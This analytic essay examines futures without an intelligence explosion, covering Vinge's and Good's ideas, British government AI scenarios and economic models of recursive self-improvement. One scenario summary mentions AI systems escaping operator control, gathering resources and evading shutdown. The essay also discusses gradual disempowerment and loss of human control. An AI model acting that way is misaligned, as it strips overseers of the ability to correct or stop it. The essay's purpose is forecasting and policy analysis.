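# Futures without an intelligence explosion, and which of them humanity could survive

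## What a future without an intelligence explosion is, and what makes one survivable

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, so that capability escalates faster than people and institutions can follow. In a non-singular future, powerful technology arrives without this runaway escalation. In the public talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vernor Vinge (2007) looked for "non-singular futures that might still be survivable". Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, had done more than anyone to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, and he still thought it the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He considered the alternatives because planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal if minds far beyond ours never appear, whereas long-term planning is close to pointless if such minds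 take over the course of events.

Before anyone can answer him, two words in his phrase need a definition: "non-singular" and "survivable".

### Explosion, singularity and other terms

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its most famous passage, quoted in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough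 to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good's premises imply that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better, how soon, or with how much electricity and how many chips and experiments. If each round of improvement is harder than the last, the loop can continue but slow down. A weak form of this loop is already running. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that OpenAI described a model it released in February 2026 as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". AI that helps to build AI is therefore not proof of an explosion, which also requires the escalation to outpace everyone else.

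Vinge's singularity is a threshold rather than a mechanism like Good's intelligence explosion, though writers often use the two terms as synonyms. The threshold is the arrival of minds that surpass humans in every intellectual respect, and Vinge held that nobody living before it can imagine what comes after. His 1993 essay listed four ways to get there: AI itself, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He distinguished his usage from that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs but seems to have meant ordinary technical progress getting ever faster. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the idea. Without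 them, he wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is a reasonable first sketch of a future without a singularity.

Three more terms describe how capable AI is or how much it changes, and none implies a speed. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, which forecasters often take to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, since millions of cheap systems that each work as well as a competent office worker might transform an economy. A superintelligent system might also have no transformative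 effect while it remained in a laboratory, even for a year.

Sarma and colleagues make a related distinction between three dates: when a capability first exists, when firms and agencies use it widely, and when its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

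### What "non-singular" leaves open

People who say there will be no intelligence explosion can mean different things. Some mean that powerful AI will not come at all, because research will stall and machines will stay roughly as capable as they are now. Others expect powerful AI to arrive gradually, passing human level in one field after another over years, with each advance in use and publicly visible before the next. Still others expect very fast progress and deny only that it will be singular in the mathematical sense.

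In that mathematical sense, growth is singular if the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. A quantity growing exponentially never does, but it can still grow very fast. If it doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in a decade. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, as Sarma and colleagues report, calls a takeoff "slow" if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. By comparison, an economy growing by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double.

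The mathematical test is of little practical use, though, because nothing physical reaches infinity, and finite growth can still be too fast for any parliament or regulator to keep up with. The futures at issue are those in which people and institutions can still respond while the change is under way. Whether they can depends on how fast the technology moves relative to their response. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes or days). Over decades, a government can pass laws and replace the ones that fail, but in days it can do almost nothing. A two-year transition is harder to classify, and much depends on whether anyone outside the laboratory can see it happening. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research could accelerate inside a company well before its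 products reach the wider economy. Institutions might then have enough time to respond but fail to do so because they didn't know about the change.

### What "survivable" means

A future is survivable if, over the coming decades, humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control of its affairs, and can recover from the disasters that occur. This definition distinguishes between several outcomes that people commonly call "catastrophe".

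Human extinction and a permanent loss of human control are both existential catastrophes, a term for extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Extinction leaves nobody to put anything right. After a permanent loss of control there are still people, perhaps billions of them, but they no longer make the decisions about resources, law and the use of force, and they can't regain the power to do so. Vinge suspected in 1993 that this could be worse than extinction. He imagined minds roughly equal to ours kept as components of larger machines, some of them so one-sided that in his own day they would have belonged in a mental hospital. He also repeated a remark by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that governments with enough technology might decide they no longer need citizens.

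A collapse counts as survivable if the survivors rebuild, even if industry, trade and a large part of the population are lost. In 2007, Vinge distinguished this case from existential catastrophe, while admitting that we know almost nothing about how such recoveries would go. Calling a collapse survivable therefore means betting that people will recover. A collapse from which nobody can recover does not count as survivable, even if some people live through it.

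The hardest word in the definition to apply is "permanently". Unlike a war, a gradual loss of control over a society may have no clear date, and it can happen without any machine misbehaving. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five imagined futures that the British Government Office for Science wrote for policymakers, gives a good example. In its Transformation Economy scenario, AI systems generally do what their operators intend, and companies hand them whole projects because it is profitable. Managers keep the final say on strategy but override the systems less and less, and by the 2030s people are likely to lose influence steadily even if every system stays secure. Nobody living through this could be sure when it became irreversible. Researchers call the process gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economy, culture and state as AI replaces people in them.

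"Survivable" is a deliberately low bar. In the same scenario, unemployment climbs to the level of a recession, only half of the people whom AI displaces find new work, and hiring for entry-level jobs collapses in many sectors. This bad future still counts as survivable because voters, unions and governments hold power and can change course. A pleasant future can fail the test. Vinge imagined, as part of the best outcome he could ask for, a world that treats unaltered humans kindly and perhaps gives them the appearance of being masters of "godlike slaves". People there might live well, but if they only appear to be masters, they no longer control their affairs and their comfort depends on somebody else's wishes.

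### Scenarios, forecasts and fiction

Nobody has observed any of these futures, so the evidence about them comes from models, historical comparisons and, to a large extent, stories experts construct. How much weight should we give these stories?

A forecast gives a probability or a date for an event, and anyone can score it once the date has passed. A scenario describes a coherent way the future might go, without assigning it a probability or date, and planners use it to ask whether a policy would still work in that future. A novelist also builds a coherent world, but has to convince readers rather than a panel of specialists, and may start from a very unlikely premise because it makes a good book. Vinge, himself a novelist, said that good science-fiction writers and good scenario planners should always be considering alternative outcomes.

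The British Government Office for Science is unusually open about how it built its scenarios. It developed a first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts and published it in April 2025. The team first chose five "critical uncertainties", important factors that nobody can predict with confidence: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each factor, they described two plausible extremes in 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. They then checked every extreme against every other and removed the inconsistent combinations, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

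For the new set, of June 2026, the office rewrote the narratives and made the displacement of workers a factor of its own, since reviewers had objected that the first set mixed up how widely firms use AI with what it does to jobs. That makes six uncertainties. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each of them, relative to what is plausible for 2030. Even the lowest capability score stands for AI substantially better than that of 2026, so none of the five is a world without powerful AI. Four of the six scores give the outline:

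| Scenario | AI progress to 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Security | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | slows | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | slows | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | continues | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | continues | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Take-Off | accelerates sharply | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Only the Take-Off scenario contains an intelligence explosion, in which automated AI research sets off rapid recursive improvement. In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI systems also do a large share of AI research, but returns diminish because computing power and good data run short.

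The experts picked the scenarios for variety and the office did not estimate how likely they are, so the table does not imply that an explosion has a one-in-five chance. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but differ in security, although many readers would expect slower progress to mean more safety. In Slow Burn, defences generally keep pace with attacks. In Open Frontier, powerful models that anyone can download and modify spread widely, criminal groups run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that go on to gather resources and evade shutdown. The office does not show that this will happen, but it does show that planners can infer little about security from a slowdown alone.

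The five scenarios also have gaps that matter for judging which futures are survivable. None combines high capability with low adoption, because the Government Office for Science generally assumed that more capable AI would be more widely used, though it concedes that law, culture or organisational inertia could prove this wrong. None has governments deliberately stopping or restricting AI. The office left out British policy so that departments could test their own policies against the results. The scenarios also stop at 2030, with a few paragraphs on the years to 2040, whereas survival depends on what happens over decades.

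Sarma and colleagues give reasons to doubt that forecasts are more rigorous than scenarios. AGI has not arrived, so no forecaster has a track record in predicting it, and success with short, well-defined questions may not carry over. Forecasts also vary greatly with the wording of the question. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts can also alter what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a target that the chip industry planned around. If a government adopts one set of scenarios as its shared baseline, as the British office hopes its own government will, those scenarios may similarly alter what they describe.

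They advise using forecasts the way defence planners use contingencies. Planners choose cases that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and prepare for them without waiting for agreement on the odds of a war. This seems right to me as a rule for preparing, but it doesn't address a weakness of scenarios that the same review mentions: a chain of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. If a story has ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely, the whole story has a probability of about 35 percent, and with twenty steps about 12 percent.

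Fiction has this weakness in a stronger form. Sarma and colleagues recommend it as a complement when thinking about sharp breaks with the past, and they credit it with some predictive success because cyberspace and the attention economy appeared in novels before they existed. The evidence for that success is thin, because nobody counts the novels whose predictions failed. But unlike a table of scores, a novel can help readers grasp what daily life under some arrangement would be like.

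The RAND review should be read with some caution. It discloses that language models drafted most of the prose while humans directed, corrected and checked it, and it does not claim to survey the literature systematically. It also mostly assumes that present trends in AI will continue. It calls a new "AI winter", a long period of stagnation, plausible but does not develop the idea. Work on the timing of AGI is naturally biased in this way, because people who study when something will arrive spend little time on futures in which it doesn't arrive.

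### Four families of futures

What prevents the explosion is the most useful way to sort non-singular futures, because the obstacle also shapes the dangers that remain.

In the first family, AI progress stalls before AI can improve itself quickly, because researchers run out of ideas, data, computing power or money. In a version Vinge described in 1993, engineers fail to automate the design of better hardware, the performance curves flatten, and the world has some very powerful machines, but nothing ever "wakes up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

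In another family of futures, laboratories keep making progress but AI spreads slowly, because firms have to reorganise, courts have to settle who is liable, and power stations and factories take years to build. Slow diffusion prevents an intelligence explosion only if better AI depends on things that the wider world supplies at its own pace, such as chips, electricity and practical experience. That premise is disputed. If it is wrong, an explosion could still happen inside the laboratory, which is why Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of progress there and the speed of diffusion outside as separate questions.

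AI may also improve steadily and gradually replace people in work and decision-making. Transformation Economy belongs to this family of futures. No single step is large enough to cause alarm, so the word "permanently" is hardest to apply to this family.

Finally, governments may hold AI back through treaties, laws or control of chips. Vinge did not believe they could, arguing that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. His argument is weaker against an agreement whose members can check on one another than against a country that acts alone.

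The actual future may mix these families or pass from one to the next, and it will remain without an intelligence explosion only as long as the obstacle preventing one holds. The Government Office for Science warns that a sudden breakthrough after a slow decade could catch institutions off guard, and that the Transformation Economy scenario could end in the complete automation of AI research.

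## What could keep AI progress from running away

A machine that can design better machines will set off an intelligence explosion only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one, though Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Economists have an equation that relates these two effects, and much of the recent dispute is about one number in it.

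### One equation and one exponent

The equation is dA/dt = kA^r. A is the level of AI technology, for example how much useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the speed at which that level rises. The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly A affects the speed. If r equals 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. Doubling A more than doubles the speed if r is above 1 and less than doubles it if r is below 1.

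If A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year, A initially grows at a rate of 100 percent a year, whatever the exponent r. With r = 1.2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, where t is the time in years. A becomes infinite after five years, when the divisor reaches zero. With r = 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5, which keeps rising but is finite at every date.

| Exponent r | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
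|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 19 | 32 | 243 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 3,125 | infinite | – |

After a year, the three curves would be hard to tell apart with imperfect measurements. Even on the lowest curve, AI would become 243 times as efficient within a decade, although its growth rate would have fallen from 100 percent a year to 33 percent.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes the exponent as r = 1 + λ − β, starting from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Lambda (λ) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. In practice, researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so λ is below 1. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy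 ones run out.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent is 1 − β and progress is slower than exponential. When AI does the research, the number of researchers also grows with A, because the same chips can run twice as many copies of a system that is twice as efficient. This raises the exponent, r, to 1 − β + λ, so growth in this model is singular exactly when λ exceeds β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2, and with the two values swapped it is 0.8.

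Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects A to reach infinity in reality. They expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until the food runs out. He also points out that this version of the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the number of copies of a researcher grows but none of them becomes cleverer.

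Researchers can estimate λ/β, called the return to research, from history. As long as software improves at a steady rate, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A return above 1 means an r above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) used this method in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to ask whether AI could take off through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. One of their cases is image recognition. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run the best image recognition algorithms at constant accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort took longer than that to double, the return was above 1.

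Several others have made such estimates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models the size and speed of the take-off in more detail. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer vision. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI compares these results with his own in the most recent estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

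| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields of computing | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

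Most of the central values are a little above 1, which favours an explosion, but only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. The estimates are also not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on a 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. A laboratory must design, train and test a successor before that successor can start work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that whether growth can be singular depends on it.

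If AI improves in discrete rounds, and no round can be shorter than some minimum, singular growth (reaching infinity in finite time) is impossible, however large the finite gain in each round. Suppose each round adds the square of the level already reached, so that A becomes A + A². Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes three million in the fifth round. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², would reach infinity after one unit of time. In rounds, the level stays finite because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

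Growth becomes singular only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and after four years infinitely many doublings have taken place. But if the rounds shrink only to a half, a third, a quarter of the original length and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity.

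Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months. An AI can rewrite the software scaffolding around a model in seconds, but the scaffolding is a small part of the system, and the gains from improving it would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

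This argument is strong against singular growth but weak against dangerous growth. If each round in the squaring example took six months, A would pass three million after two and a half years. That growth is faster than any exponential, even though A stays finite. Ord himself finds a less extreme path plausible. In it, progress starts at the exponential pace of human research, accelerates as AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter, settles into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and then levels off at some ceiling.

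Even a constant speed-up, without further acceleration, could be dangerous. In Ord's example, AI research runs ten times as fast as before, so each year brings a decade of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same factor to the twentieth century. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Since people don't speed up along with their technology, the paper also compares this to a century of normal technical change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

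Humanity's survival depends more on how long the minimum generation time is than on whether one exists. If the minimum were two years, a government could study each generation of AI before the next one arrived, but if it were two weeks, the government would have little more time than in a true singularity. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, which would take them little effort and give outsiders a figure that matters more than most benchmark scores.

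### The slowest task

The simple equation also assumes that AI can do all of the research. If a project has ten necessary steps of equal length and AI does nine of them instantly, the tenth still takes as long as before, so the project runs only ten times as fast. If AI instantly does a share s of such tasks, total speed rises by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s). Automating half of the tasks at most doubles the speed, and automating 99 percent raises it by at most a factor of 100.

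Economists call lagging steps "weak links". Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed them in a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth that later work builds on. As Tadepalli explains, rapid progress in some tasks can't sustain economy-wide growth in their model while other essential tasks lag, so they treat full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) also study AI and growth with a model in which machines take over tasks one by one. Tadepalli applies almost the same mechanics to AI research.

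His reason is that models which only count copies of a researcher assume that enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. This has the absurd consequence that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, capability determines which tasks AI can do, and efficiency determines how much work it can do on them.

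The ceiling of 1/(1 − s) applies in the strictest case, where extra work of one kind cannot make up for a shortage of another. Research is often more flexible. A team short of expert judgement might run a hundred cheap tests instead of a single well-chosen one. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 in the strictest case and rises as tasks replace each other more easily. For values below 1, Tadepalli's ceiling is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). At his central value of 0.61, automating 90 percent of tasks would allow a speed-up of about 370 times, compared with 10 times in the strictest case. Published estimates of σ vary widely, so we can't infer much about how much faster a laboratory could go just from a claim that AI does 90 percent of its research.

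The share of automated tasks also changes. To estimate how fast, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Combining it with the lengths of 96 test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to humans. Starting from 90 percent automation, one doubling would raise the share to 96 percent and a second to 98.4 percent. Even the strict ceiling would rise from 10 to 25 and then to about 62. Automation can therefore spread fast enough to permit an explosion, even if some human task always remains.

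The calculation assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, which is easy to doubt. An expert may need only ten minutes to choose between two research directions, but that choice may still be harder to automate than a week of programming. If such short but difficult judgements hold research back, the time horizon makes automation look faster than it is.

Efficiency has to improve as well. If AI can do more kinds of work but the number of chips and the efficiency of the software stay the same, the laboratory spreads the same machine labour over more tasks. Tadepalli therefore concludes that an explosion requires the returns to research on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, the figure in the table above. He ran 200,000 simulations, varying his inputs over the range of published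 evidence, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it reflects how he chose the ranges.

The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the tighter of the two constraints in 80 percent of the cases. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. The rate of efficiency progress is the input that matters most and the one researchers disagree about most, with published estimates differing by a factor of ten.

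### Computing power

In Tadepalli's model, computing power is used only to run the automated researchers. The model leaves out the chips a laboratory needs for training and experiments, which could limit progress. If experiments are the constraint, a million brilliant AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting to use the same chips.

Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of chips and the months it takes to train each new generation of models would slow progress, but they think laboratories could work around both. Better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power that an experiment or a training run needs. If this continued, the same chips could run more experiments and run them sooner, and progress could keep accelerating.

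Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, this time between research computing and human thought, from what laboratories have bought. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If it can stand in for researchers, laboratories should have responded by buying much more of it per employee, and σ is estimated from the strength of that response. If σ is above 1, each can largely replace the other, and an explosion remains possible if λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips limits useful research effort, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. In that case human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

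The study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and its estimate of σ depended entirely on how the model was set up. The first version counted raw computing power and put σ at 2.58, which means that computing and researchers replace each other easily. The second version instead counted the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its best models. Because those models keep growing, such experiments have become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. This version put σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and at 0 extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

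Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was one third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes in advance the number of large experiments per training run, whose effect the second model is supposed to estimate. They concede that the one-third figure could be badly wrong. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio was constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it was.

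The theory behind the two models is more useful than the numbers because it shows that the disagreement is about how large experiments must be. If small experiments are good enough, Eth and Davidson's workaround succeeds, since every gain in efficiency allows more experiments on the same chips. If experiments must be close in size to the best models, efficiency gains don't help, because they also allow the laboratory to train a more powerful model, and a test at the new frontier uses the same share of the chips as before. Skill in predicting large results from small tests could still help. An AI that could learn from experiments a thousandth of full size could run a thousand times as many, and if AI became better at this than people, the constraint would loosen.

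Computing power may also limit how much AI gains from better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses findings by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress depends on scale. In pretraining, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Some of the best ideas help only in very large training runs. If laboratories stopped buying chips, discoveries of this kind would eventually stop making their models more capable, however quickly AI produced them.

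### How strong the feedback is today

Cunningham and colleagues, a group made up mostly of economists, also tried to calculate whether AI's present contribution to AI research is large enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year
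- the gain in capability from better algorithms, about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks
- the gain in research effort from a more capable model, for which they have almost no direct evidence

An acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three factors exceeds 1. With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

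One estimate of how close laboratories are to the threshold comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown conclusively that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Engineers' work is also only one of several inputs to research, so the effect on research as a whole must be smaller.

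That makes a self-sustaining acceleration over this period unlikely, but the current rate could be higher, because 9 percent is an average over more than a year of rapid change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent rate would be about 19 percent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution per point has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

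The laboratories publish other figures, but few fit into such a calculation. At Anthropic, Marina Favaro and a colleague named Wright sorted the company's model research into 378 categories of task, weighted them by staff time, and had Anthropic's own models rate how far AI had automated each one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Favaro and Wright published only overall shares, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so Tadepalli couldn't use their data in his model. Even if the 26 percent is perfectly accurate, it measures how much of the work AI leads, which is only loosely connected with how fast the work gets done. In the strict weak-link case, making a quarter of the tasks infinitely fast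 speeds up the whole by a third.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Such a system adds a great deal of labour, but humans still choose what to investigate, and that step could plausibly be the one that limits the pace of progress.

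Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI self-improvement is further along. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This conflicts less with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues than it may seem, because people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that writes some of its successor's code to AI that designs the successor alone. To avoid confusion, Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether an acceleration can sustain itself. AI can contribute more and more to AI research for years while the loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration without more chips and staff.

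Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress will speed up. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on short-term questions, gave it 8 percent. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about a different event, since an AI that can build its successor might not do so any faster than people did.

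A measured acceleration also might not last. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI may improve one part of the process very quickly until another part, which it can't improve, accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. Some parts also have a natural limit. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double its speed, however intelligent it becomes. Growth would then speed up only temporarily. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from his equations. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would be faster than exponential but would not point to a singularity. No measurement over a limited period can prove or exclude a singularity without assumptions about how the process continues.

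The supply of chips and staff for AI development isn't permanently fixed. Better AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues find that this loop could produce self-sustaining acceleration even if software improvements alone couldn't, though it would be slower because it requires building factories and power stations.

AI progress could also accelerate in only some fields. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and the tuning of algorithms. These skills also help build better AI, so the feedback loop could run fast without making AI much better at work whose results take months to judge. Mathematics and computational chemistry might then advance very quickly, while drug development and particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments, would speed up much less.

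## Futures in which AI progress stalls

AI progress may stall before AI can do enough research to set off an intelligence explosion. Vinge based his 2007 talk on such a stall. British and European scenario planners have since described stalls that leave the world with far more powerful AI than his did, and with different dangers.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge's chain of events begins with software, because people never learn to write programs that make proper use of ever more powerful hardware. Human engineers still do the programming, and ambitious projects fail more and more spectacularly, until some have to be abandoned. The Long Now Foundation's summary of Vinge's talk mentions real precedents at the FBI, the IRS and air traffic control. Attempts at total automation do worst. Human flight controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could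 send a dozen to the same point at once.

Customers then stop paying for faster chips that nobody can exploit, so manufacturers improve them more slowly. Moore's law ends for lack of demand, perhaps long before chips reach a physical limit. Materials science stagnates next, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving longest. The world ends up with superb audio-visual entertainment and enormous databases, but without the software to make good use of them. Few people are surprised when human-level AI fails to appear. Vinge called the early years of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

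This stall reinforces itself because each failure removes some of the means of ending it. It reverses the loop in which better AI brings in money to buy more chips.

Vinge thought that if AI progress stalled, humanity's chances of surviving the century might get worse, because environmental damage, scarce resources and war would still threaten it and no superhuman intelligence would arrive to help. He also quoted a rule he attributed to Steve Edelson, that the number of important insights people fail to have grows exponentially, because knowledge accumulates faster than human minds can work through it. Slower progress might give people time to catch up, and perhaps to rewrite a century of bad software, though Vinge plainly didn't believe they would.

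Two years earlier, in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) had given computing specialists a more general scheme. He advised them to distrust every extrapolation of a trend, work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. Three of his four scenarios came from asking whether exponential growth in hardware would level off, collapse or continue.

"Legacy Software Forever", in which growth levels off, is an early version of the Age of Failed Dreams. Vinge added a rule he called Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's law, which states that the effectiveness of software rises at most with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware doubles in power every two years, it becomes about a thousand times as powerful in twenty, while software improves by at most ten equal steps. This helps to explain why buyers might lose interest, since each doubling in hardware power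 would bring them no more improvement in software than the last. Vinge offered no data for the rule, and it is best read as a programmer's complaint, stated precisely.

In "The Machines Stop", hardware collapses. Vinge doubted that software could cause a complete failure as long as many different programs did the same jobs. He worried about semiconductors because nearly everything depends on them and certain parts are identical everywhere, so one cause, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could disable them all. He argued that people ignore a catastrophic risk they can't quantify when the behaviour that creates it keeps bringing larger rewards. One of his remedies was to encourage hobbyists who build electronics without semiconductors, because they might save civilisation even if they didn't save many lives in absolute terms.

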